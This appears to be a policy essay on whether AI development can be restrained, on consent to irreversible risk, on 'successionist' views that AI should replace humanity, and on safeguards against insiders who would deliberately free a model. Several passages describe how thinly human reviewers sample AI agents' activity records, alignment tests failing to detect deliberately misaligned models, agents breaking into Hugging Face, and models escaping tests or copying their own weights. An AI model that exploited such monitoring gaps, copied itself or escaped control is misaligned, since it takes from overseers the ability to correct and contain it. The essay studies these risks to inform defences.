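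### What the industry did together

In July, staff at AI companies had called for slower progress in a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. The letter couldn't bind their employers, but in September Amodei took up the phrase in its title and proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Then companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

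Amodei thinks the pause that campaigners wanted in 2023 would have been mostly wasted. He wrote that models were then so weak that studying them for signs of deception would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and attack, so researchers would have something to study during a pause. This answers the objection that a pause only delays the same disaster, at least if companies do the research.

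Several rival chief executives supported outside evaluators, but not all of them accepted a slowdown. Jensen Huang, then the head of Nvidia, dismissed the idea of a pause, and Mark Zuckerberg wanted each laboratory to set its own pace, according to Cyprus Mail. Sam Altman agreed to pace development but wrote that this didn't mean stopping. The Free Press Journal reports that he saw no need to wait for a new law or an exemption from antitrust rules, which can forbid competitors from agreeing to slow down. OpenAI had started to write a "safety case", an explicit argument that a training run is safe, before runs likely to make a model much more capable.

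On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Such an accord helps companies that already want to behave well, but it does much less to restrain those that decide to ignore it, which are the companies the inevitability argument is about.

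By the end of November, the two leading companies were asking for different limits. Amodei wanted to slow AI's improvement. Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limiting how much more intelligent than people superintelligence becomes, with the limit able to rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. A speed limit alone would still let AI become a thousand times smarter than people, only later. A limit on intelligence would prevent that for as long as it lasted, but somebody would have to measure intelligence well enough to enforce it.

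Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's strategy works against its own call for restraint. Anthropic wants a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be responsible. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's good practices won them over, and says those companies then take much more interest in that practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz admires this but objects that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which encourages others to race too. He adds that a company in second place can still set a good example.

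Congress could settle the matter for American companies. Nobody governs the world, but somebody does govern California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. Amodei's five proposed principles for legislation would require:

- risk assessments before a company trains, uses or releases a new frontier model
- tests and audits by the government or by outsiders it approves
- independent evaluators inside the companies
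- the waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend
- safety standards that rise with a model's abilities

The authorities could block a model that failed. A bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would go further, banning superintelligence and pausing advanced AI development until federal safety rules existed.

Neither plan was law by early December. Congress had mostly failed to act on AI, though Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expected this to change when Democrats take control of both chambers in January. Trump could veto a bill, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override him. The United States hasn't chosen to restrain its AI companies, but these political obstacles don't show that it would be unable to.

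### What governments did

The inevitability argument is strongest when applied to restraint between states. Amodei himself calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Trump told a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November that the United States would not allow "any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He also said AI had some bad elements and people had to be careful with it.

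Even so, the two governments have started to talk. Trump and Xi Jinping ended their September summit in Washington without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), but both governments then announced a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes the two announcements, which are almost identical except that the Chinese one uses "AI" where the White House one uses "Super Intelligence".

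Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, expected the dialogue to include an exchange of methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The governments scheduled the next round for 27 November. Ten days beforehand, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither side had said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert.

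Bessent said that Trump and Xi had also agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. An officer who approved every recommendation would satisfy the agreement but have no more control than the water minister who signed every order.

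Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by Xinhua, China's state news agency, that Xi asked Trump to work with him to keep AI under human control. But at a forum in Hong Kong in December, Chinese advisers rejected the American companies' calls for a slowdown. Gao Wen, who sits on a national AI advisory committee, said that development comes before everything else, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. He would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or change their goals by themselves.

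Gao's exception could matter more than his slogan because it covers the systems that people who fear loss of control most want to restrict. Another speaker, Gong Ke, favoured safety standards and compulsory incident reports like those in civil aviation. Two countries that disagree about how fast AI in general should develop could still agree on rules for its most dangerous forms.

Competition makes even that harder. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Washington further restricted China's access to advanced chips in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting. Amodei supports three bills that would restrict it even more. A larger American lead would give American companies more room to slow down, but it would also give China a reason to see their talk of safety as a trick. Chinese state media have already accused Amodei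 of defending American hegemony.

Bessent also said that China is probably "many years behind" in building its own chips. If he is right, the United States could pause for longer than its leaders suggest without falling behind. But he used the point to defend export controls, and he still wanted American laboratories to keep their lead.

No government agreed in 2026 to slow its AI development in return for another doing the same. This is some evidence that a race between states is likely to continue, but it doesn't show that the race is unavoidable, because neither government has seriously tried to negotiate an end to it.

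### What would settle the factual dispute

A claim that something is inevitable is easy to refute in principle. If the leading companies and both governments held back a valuable system for several years, and inspectors could confirm it, that would show restraint is possible for that long. A pause of 11 days falls far short of that test. A fairer early test would be whether a company obeyed a limit after a rival had overtaken it.

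The strongest evidence that restraint is impossible would be a serious agreement that failed, for example if states accepted inspections and several of them secretly trained forbidden systems anyway. Restraint also depends on how much computing power training requires. Inspectors can find a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city, but if one person could train a superintelligence on a few ordinary computers, almost no agreement could hold. People who think restraint is impossible should say how much computing power they expect training to need, because their case depends on it.

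### Consent to an irreversible step

Even if restraint is possible, somebody has to decide whether to use it. The case for consent starts from the ordinary rule that nobody may risk another person's life without that person's agreement or some authority to decide for them. A ship's captain may take passengers through a storm because they chose to board and accepted his command, but that doesn't entitle him to take them over a waterfall because he thinks the river below is beautiful. An AI developer has even less authority than the captain, because most of the people whose lives are at stake never agreed to let the developer decide for them.

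Consent needn't be unanimous, since governments often do irreversible things without everyone's support. A parliament may flood a valley to build a dam, permanently destroying the villages there, but the villagers can claim compensation and voters can remove the government. People who had lost control of AI could do neither. A decision to risk that therefore needs much broader support than a dam does, and the agreement of a company's board isn't enough.

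Company leaders accept part of this. Amodei wrote in September that society must have a say in how people use AI, and that pacing would give the public more time to deliberate. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, wants democratic governments to decide, not just be consulted. Common Dreams quotes a post in which he says a halt to training new frontier models would let society "catch its breath" and discuss how to proceed.

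A successionist can reply that moral progress often happens before most people support it. The US Supreme Court struck down bans on interracial marriage in 1967, and Gallup found the next year that only about one in five Americans approved of such marriages. If the court had waited for majority approval, thousands of couples would have gone without a basic right for decades. The successionist could argue that humans may now be a prejudiced majority in the same way, denying justice to AI systems.

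This reply is a good reason not to let a majority decide how to treat an AI system that can suffer, but it doesn't justify replacing humanity. The court let couples marry, but it didn't make anyone else marry or leave the country. The losing majority kept their own marriages, their votes and the chance to change their minds, and most of their children and grandchildren came to agree with the court. If humanity were replaced, no later generation of people could say whether the minority had been right.

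Minorities who felt ahead of their time have also done terrible things, so being outnumbered is no evidence of being right. Many educated reformers in the early twentieth century thought eugenics was scientific progress, and American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under laws they promoted. Even Derek Shiller, who argues for replacing humans with artificial beings, rules out doing it by force.

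### What the polls can tell us

The available polls suggest that successionists would lose a vote. In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults about superhuman AI. Sixty-four per cent opposed developing it now, a figure that combines people who would accept it once it is proven safe and controllable with people who would never accept it. About 5 per cent supported fast, unregulated development. The Institute organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so it had a stake in the result.

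In the Sentience Institute's older AIMS survey, most Americans supported a ban on sentient AI. That ban would rule out the conscious successor that Daniel Faggella hopes for, although the respondents may have been thinking about the AI's suffering and not about humans being replaced.

Neither poll asked whether AI should replace humanity. Someone who welcomes a superintelligence that cures diseases could still be horrified by one that takes over. A fair question about replacement would have to specify whether the humans die, dwindle or merge with the machines, and whether the machines are conscious, because successionists disagree on both. Faggella seems to expect most people to be against him, judging by his remark to Brad Carson at the symposium.

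Elections are a less precise measure. A commentator told Newsweek that voters in the November midterms had shown they were "unhappy about AI". But they were also voting on prices, immigration and Donald Trump, so the result is little evidence of their views on superintelligence.

Better polls would still not settle who may decide. A poll records what people want at the time, often on a subject they have hardly thought about, and answering a survey doesn't authorise anyone to act. Americans are also only about 4 per cent of the world's population. But polls can expose a false claim to speak for the public. If most people would rather wait, that should trouble a company that says it is building superintelligence for humanity.

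A worldwide vote would have more authority than a poll, but a majority can't sign away a minority's lives. If 60 per cent of the world's eight billion people voted to let AI replace humans, 3.2 billion would not have agreed to it, and they couldn't move to a country where humans were still in charge.

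## Who could act on each motive, and what would stop them

A motive is dangerous only in someone who can act on it. An ecological extremist with a laptop may want civilisation to end but have no way to end it. An engineer who maintains an AI company's servers could do far more, even if he only half believes in the cause.

### How many people hold each motive

The AI Impacts survey, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), asked researchers how likely human extinction is, not whether they would mind it. The median answer was 5 per cent, but *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 16.2 per cent, which is much higher because some respondents gave very large figures. Their answers don't show whether they would be horrified or content.

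Estimates of how many would be content come from people who mix with AI researchers. Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer who works at Microsoft, told the Wall Street Journal that he often heard such views at dinners and parties. Some researchers thought that having children made people too committed to the human species. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes him saying that the believers are few but "happen to be positioned in stations of great influence". But influence doesn't guarantee access. Richard Sutton, the most eminent of them, doesn't run a big technology company or design its models, as Landymore points out.

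AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) reports an estimate by Andrew Critch, who helped to devise the tree of societal risks, that about 5 per cent of AI professionals think humans should accept extinction because AI will be fitter to survive. He estimates that about 10 per cent think AI will be morally superior and the universe better off without us. If nobody holds both views, together they make up roughly one AI professional in seven. But these are one man's guesses, and his own forecast of extinction depends on such people. In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, he writes that he expects a significant and increasingly powerful fraction of humans to be "okay with" an economy that ends in human extinction. Chin and colleagues write that successionist ideas have gained momentum, but they cite Vox's article for this, so they add no independent evidence.

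Impressions like these depend heavily on whom a person talks to. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 50.5 per cent on average, about three times the researchers' mean on a similar question. Judging the field by that audience would be badly misleading, and dinner guests could be just as unrepresentative.

Counting people who call themselves successionists would also miss some who want our species to give way to another. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that many people in Silicon Valley reject the label but want "posthumans" to replace biological humans, and hope to become posthumans themselves by merging with machines or uploading their minds. Including them would make successionism much more common, but it would add few people who want to set an AI free, because someone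 who hopes a superintelligence will upload his mind needs it to do what he wants.

At least one person in a position to build advanced AI has held a strong version of the view. An engineer at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, argued on X that a future AI might have 10^100 times the moral significance of a human. He wrote that it would then be "extremely selfish" to prevent it from existing, even if it threatened him and the people he loved. He later announced that he no longer worked at xAI because of posts about his "stance on AI philosophy". TechIssuesToday, which calls his departure a firing, reports that he has since said he isn't anti-human and doesn't want extinction. These accounts don't suggest that he tried to release a model. His departure gives other employees a reason to keep similar opinions to themselves, which makes the number of believers even harder to estimate.

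There is slightly more evidence on how AI staff might react to a machine they believed was conscious. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), respondents imagined working at a technology company ten years from now and coming to believe that its largest model had subjective experience. Of 178 AI researchers, 54 per cent said they would support the project and 20 per cent said they would oppose it. Among members of the public, 42 per cent would support it and 34 per cent would oppose it. In separate groups of the public, support was 21 per cent when the scenario had no safeguards and 48 per cent when it had them. Opposing a project is much less drastic than freeing its model, but if safeguards reassure employees in the same way, a company that has them will probably employ fewer people who feel driven to free the model.

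Support for handover seems widespread, at least in San Francisco, although much of it is closer to resignation. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes a man who builds AI at a big laboratory and sees no alternative to permanent rule by an AI, which he hopes will be benevolent. He told her that he would have preferred a different outcome, but that this one was better than everyone dying. After three weeks in the city, she found that many people considered such rule one of the better outcomes. People who feel this way may not resist a handover, even if they don't campaign for one.

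The laboratories probably have far more people who knowingly risk humans losing control than people who want it to happen. Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June 2026, said that "many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone", according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading laboratories signed the July letter on pacing AI. However, a person could sign it without expecting extinction.

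Fewer people may completely dismiss the danger than the public argument suggests. In October 2026, Cybernews polled 103 researchers who had worked on AI papers. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30.4 per cent found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 33.3 per cent found it somewhat plausible. Only 7.8 per cent found it not at all plausible. The sample is small, and a "major risk" need not mean extinction. Nearly half of the researchers expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good, so many of those who were worried were presumably also hopeful.

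### Three ways to reach a powerful model

The head of a laboratory wouldn't have to steal a model to set it free. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from Apollo Research, finds that people still make the most consequential decisions at AI companies, such as whether to release a model or weaken its oversight. Those people are mainly chief executives, chief scientists, safety committees and the officers in charge of safety policy. But engineers would have to carry out an order to set a model free, and they could refuse, resign or tell the authorities.

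There is little evidence that any current leader wants this. In October 2026, Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then passes control to the main system. Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many people took the post to mean that AI should replace humanity. It could also mean that he would be proud of humanity for launching something greater, and one sentence isn't enough to tell which he meant. Leaders are much better known for taking risks they admit to. But a leader's position is the most dangerous one for someone who does want AI to replace humanity, because every step can be lawful, authorised and popular with investors.

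An employee has less authority than a chief executive, but there are many more employees, and a few of them can reach the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Many also work with the company's AI agents. Pistillo and colleagues report that in August 2026 about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time. Automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of their activity each week, and people read about 50 of those. Since the monitors flag only one or two records in every thousand, people read at most about one in a million of all records. The monitors are meant to catch misbehaving AI, but if an employee misused the agents, people would review just as little of the activity.

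Tests of the finished model might not reveal sabotage either. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish normal production models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned, such as Hacker-Opus. A company therefore shouldn't rely on these tests to detect secret tampering by an employee.

Anyone with enough hardware can run an open-weight model, including people no laboratory would hire. Nobody monitors what they do with it, and the publisher can't recall it. So many potential users will include people with every motive, so for now the models' limited capabilities are what protect everyone else. Unlike most ways of losing control, this one usually involves two people with different motives. The developer who publishes the weights may be a risk sceptic who thinks the danger is negligible, while the person who misuses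 them may welcome the danger. The unilateralist's curse also applies, since any one developer can publish alone.

### How much time closed access buys

In October 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. That is shorter than the roughly four months in which Pistillo and colleagues say AI capabilities are doubling. On those figures, closed models are ahead by a factor of

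2^(3/4) ≈ 1.7.

If we measure an agent's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete, then the best open agent can do tasks that take a person about six hours when the best closed agent can do ten-hour tasks. If the lag were a full year, the closed agent could do tasks eight times as long as the open one, which would be limited to tasks of an hour and a quarter.

Open models' average lag across many skills may differ from their lag in one dangerous skill. The lag can also change, and it would grow if the developers of open models stopped publishing their best work. It is also larger than comparisons of released models show, because companies use their most advanced agents internally before anyone else can.

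Three months is still worth having if people use it well. It may be enough time to repair software that a new model can break into. OpenAI fixed flaws in its research environments during an 11-day pause. But three months is very unlikely to be enough to learn how to verify an AI system's aims, so closed access mainly helps with dangers people already know how to fix.

### Matching measures to motives

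Some measures work by changing a person's mind or incentives. Others stop a person whose mind hasn't changed.

| Measure | Whom it can stop | Who could still go ahead | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence and outside review | Risk sceptics, and people wrong about whether an AI is conscious or trustworthy | Anyone who accepts the danger or welcomes it | Delay, and outsiders seeing company secrets |
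| Pooled decisions | Well-meaning people who have misjudged a step | Anyone who would ignore the group | Some good projects never start |
| Liability | Knowing risk-takers with money to lose | People who care more about the outcome than the money | Harder entry for small developers |
| Verified agreements | Knowing risk-takers who fear a rival | Projects too small or secret to inspect | Intrusive inspections, and later benefits |
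| Security of model weights | Thieves, and employees without authority to move the weights | Leaders, and users of open-weight models | Slower research |
| Staff vetting | Employees with a record of threats or theft | People with no record, and the owners | Suspicion, and a threat to free speech |
| Divided authority | A person acting alone | A group that agrees | Slower decisions |
| Limits on access | Strangers with harmful aims | Insiders | More power for those who keep access |

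Evidence can change sceptics' minds if they trust its source. Companies' reports on how far they have automated their research are currently voluntary, occasional and based on their own measures. Pistillo and colleagues want a US government centre for AI standards to assemble a task force and quickly write a minimum standard for these reports. Outside reviewers could also change the mind of someone who wants to free an AI, if they found good reason to think the system felt nothing. But proof that a system was lethal would only encourage someone who wanted to kill everyone.

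Deciding as a group helps most when the group meets before anyone can take the irreversible step. For example, a developer could ask several others to assess an open-weight model independently before publishing it. If the developer asks afterwards, the others can point out a mistake but can't help undo it.

Liability can deter people who understand the danger and are tempted anyway, but it is weakest for the largest disasters. If a company worth $1 trillion had an AI that did $100 trillion of damage, it could pay for at most 1 per cent of the harm, so it would give the risk too little weight. Lawmakers could narrow this gap by charging companies for near misses, such as a model getting out of a test without hurting anyone, because companies can afford to pay for failures that small.

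Verified agreements deal with a different temptation, the fear that a rival is cheating. Let G be what a company gains by breaking an agreement unnoticed, P what it loses if inspectors catch it, and d the probability that they do. Cheating pays only if

(1 − d) × G > d × P.

To deter cheating, the penalty must be more than four times the gain if inspectors catch one cheat in five, but only just over a quarter of the gain if they catch four in five. Good inspection therefore makes an agreement possible between countries that would never accept severe penalties. The July letter said the world lacks the "technical and governance tools" to pace AI deliberately, and those tools presumably include inspection. American voters may be more willing to act than their government. In a Data for Progress poll of more than 1,300 likely voters, 68 per cent supported the Sanders and Casar bill, including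 63 per cent of Republicans.

None of this would deter someone who wants humans to lose control. A successionist may not care about lawsuits, and someone who expects to die with everyone else has no reason to fear a fine. The remaining measures against them have to work without their cooperation.

Securing the weights is the most straightforward safeguard, because it works regardless of why someone wants to copy them. It also works against an AI system that tries to copy itself. Apollo Research has argued that misaligned agents are a new form of insider risk, and a company that bars any employee from moving the weights alone can apply the same rule to its agents.

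Dividing authority makes it much less likely that someone with a rare motive can act on it. Suppose 100 people at a company can each release a model, and each independently has a one-in-10,000 chance of wanting to. The chance that at least one of them wants to is about 1 per cent. If a release needs two people, the chance that at least two want to is about 0.005 per cent, roughly 200 times lower. The benefit is smaller if people who want a release recruit one another, and it nearly disappears if the second person approves requests without checking them.

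The second person could also be a machine. Anthropic says that its Claude sessions spend around 80 per cent of their time waiting for a human, so removing the human could make that work up to five times as fast. Pistillo and colleagues expect such pressure to lead companies to give AI agents authority over final decisions. A rogue executive would then have to get past an AI system instead of a colleague, and a company that can't verify its agents' aims can't know which of them would refuse the executive. A sensible compromise would require two people to approve only the few decisions that are severe or hard to reverse. Waiting a day for a signature would add little delay to these decisions, since training a model takes months.

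### Safeguard research since 2025

The first *International AI Safety Report* found in early 2025 that researchers had done little work on safeguards against intentional loss of control. They have since done more work that would help, though most of it has another purpose.

Apollo Research's playbook, published that November, proposes limits that don't depend on knowing what an AI system is capable of or inclined to do. For each use, the people responsible should ask how much harm a failure could cause, which actions the system can take, and which of those it needs, then grant only the permissions the job requires. The playbook also warns that future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting more. If users can't grant dangerous permissions, a chatbot can't get them by persuading someone who has grown attached to it.

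Other researchers have worked on open-weight models, where permissions are useless because the user sets them. In 2025, a team from the research group EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute filtered texts about dangerous biology out of a model's training data. The model still lacked most of this knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training meant to add it. Filtering is a real advance against someone who wants help with a weapon, but it does less to prevent loss of control, because it removes knowledge and leaves the model able to follow an instruction to resist people.

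This work still largely leaves out people who want to cause a loss of control. Apollo Research describes a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has so much capability and access that a single trigger could cause disaster. It considers two kinds of trigger, misalignment and other malfunctions, but not a person who deliberately gives the order. Its main recommendation, that society avoid or delay entering that state, would still help, because outside that state one person's order would not be enough to cause disaster.

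### The price of vetting and closed access

*Suicidal Compassion* says that the US government might do well to block utilitarians' influence on AI companies once AI can do more of the research, a much more drastic step than checking employees for theft. Utilitarians think we should maximise the total well-being of all sentient beings, and the essay argues that they could come to prefer a universe of blissful AI systems to one with people in it. It calls their influence on AI companies a "severe insider threat".

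Some of the essay's evidence is relevant, such as its citation of the utilitarian philosopher Matthew Adelstein, who has argued for handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs" because they are more likely than humans to answer moral questions correctly. But the essay also relies on old house-shares and marriages that connect Anthropic's leaders to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. Such personal ties are poor evidence that someone wants AI to replace humans. The essay concedes that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse human extinction.

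A test of belief would also catch mostly harmless people. By Critch's estimate, a company with 3,000 AI professionals employs about 300 who would accept extinction for moral reasons. If only one of them would ever act on that view, the company would have to dismiss the other 299 as well to be sure of removing that person, who would also have the most reason to lie on the test. According to the AI Frontiers essay, effective altruists hold leading positions in alignment at several companies. A purge could therefore remove many of the people working to keep AI under control.

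Such a test would be worse if a government ran it. A private company that parts ways with an employee over his posts may be treating him unfairly, but he can keep his opinions and work elsewhere. The First Amendment rightly restricts what the US government may do to people for their beliefs. The essay also recommends a replacement philosophy for AI systems, called Eigenism, in which people care about others according to how closely connected they are. A government with the power to exclude one moral theory and favour another could one day choose successionism. It is safer to vet conduct, such as threats of violence or repeated attempts to access files that a job doesn't require. These checks would miss a patient believer with a clean record, which is one reason to divide authority.

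Closed access can also hurt the victims of attacks. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with closed AI models, but their guardrails blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish a victim studying an attack from someone planning one. Information Age's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data* reports that Hugging Face then used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. If every capable model had been closed, Hugging Face would have needed a rival's permission to defend itself. AI companies could reduce this problem by approving trustworthy defenders in advance.

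Strict rules on who can use the most capable AI could increase support for handing control to AI, even as they keep out people who want to cause mass harm. The fewer people who have access, the more power each of them has, and the better handover looks to someone who would rather let a machine make decisions than a handful of executives. Governments could limit this effect by requiring companies to give approved outsiders access and by letting people appeal if they are refused.

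### Deliberate release in current law

Apollo Research notes that loss of control appears in both California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Neither has a separate rule for someone who causes it on purpose.

SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most advanced models. One of the catastrophes it covers is a model that evades the control of its developer or user and contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The largest developers must publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer by people inside or outside the company. This duty covers a transfer by the rogue engineer, but it binds only his employer. It does little about a chief executive who authorises the transfer himself, and he could argue that a model he deliberately set free has not evaded anyone's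 control. The law also protects some employees who report a catastrophic danger, and that could matter more in his case. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a millionth of the value of a $1 trillion company.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to report the theft, accidental release or escape of a model's weights. Under that version, a model's unsupervised conduct could count towards a "critical harm" if a human who did the same would be guilty of a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. This test applied to the model's conduct, not to anyone's reasons for releasing it. Later amendments brought the Act closer to California's law.

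The European code comes closest to covering deliberate release. It defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, whatever the cause. Companies that sign it must plan for insider threats and run background checks on staff who could access unreleased weights. Signing is voluntary, but the code helps companies meet duties under the EU's AI Act that are binding. The code's security measures also stop applying to a model once its developer publishes the weights, so they do not protect against someone who downloads them.

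All three sets of rules regulate companies. Criminal law applies to individuals, and their intent does matter. Under the *Model Penal Code*, someone who releases an AI system in order to kill people, or believing that it will, could be guilty of attempted murder even if the system fails. The racer who estimates the danger at one in ten could not be, because he neither wants the deaths nor believes they will happen. At worst he would be guilty of recklessly endangering others, which is a misdemeanour under the Code even if he endangered everyone alive.

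A successionist who wanted AI to take over peacefully might not be guilty of even that. None of these laws makes giving up humanity's control an offence in itself, so a prosecutor would need to find another crime, such as stealing the weights or breaking into a computer. Police can often step in earlier when people plan a crime together, because agreeing to commit a crime can itself be a conspiracy. But conspiracy normally requires at least two people, so someone working only with AI agents is presumably not guilty of it.
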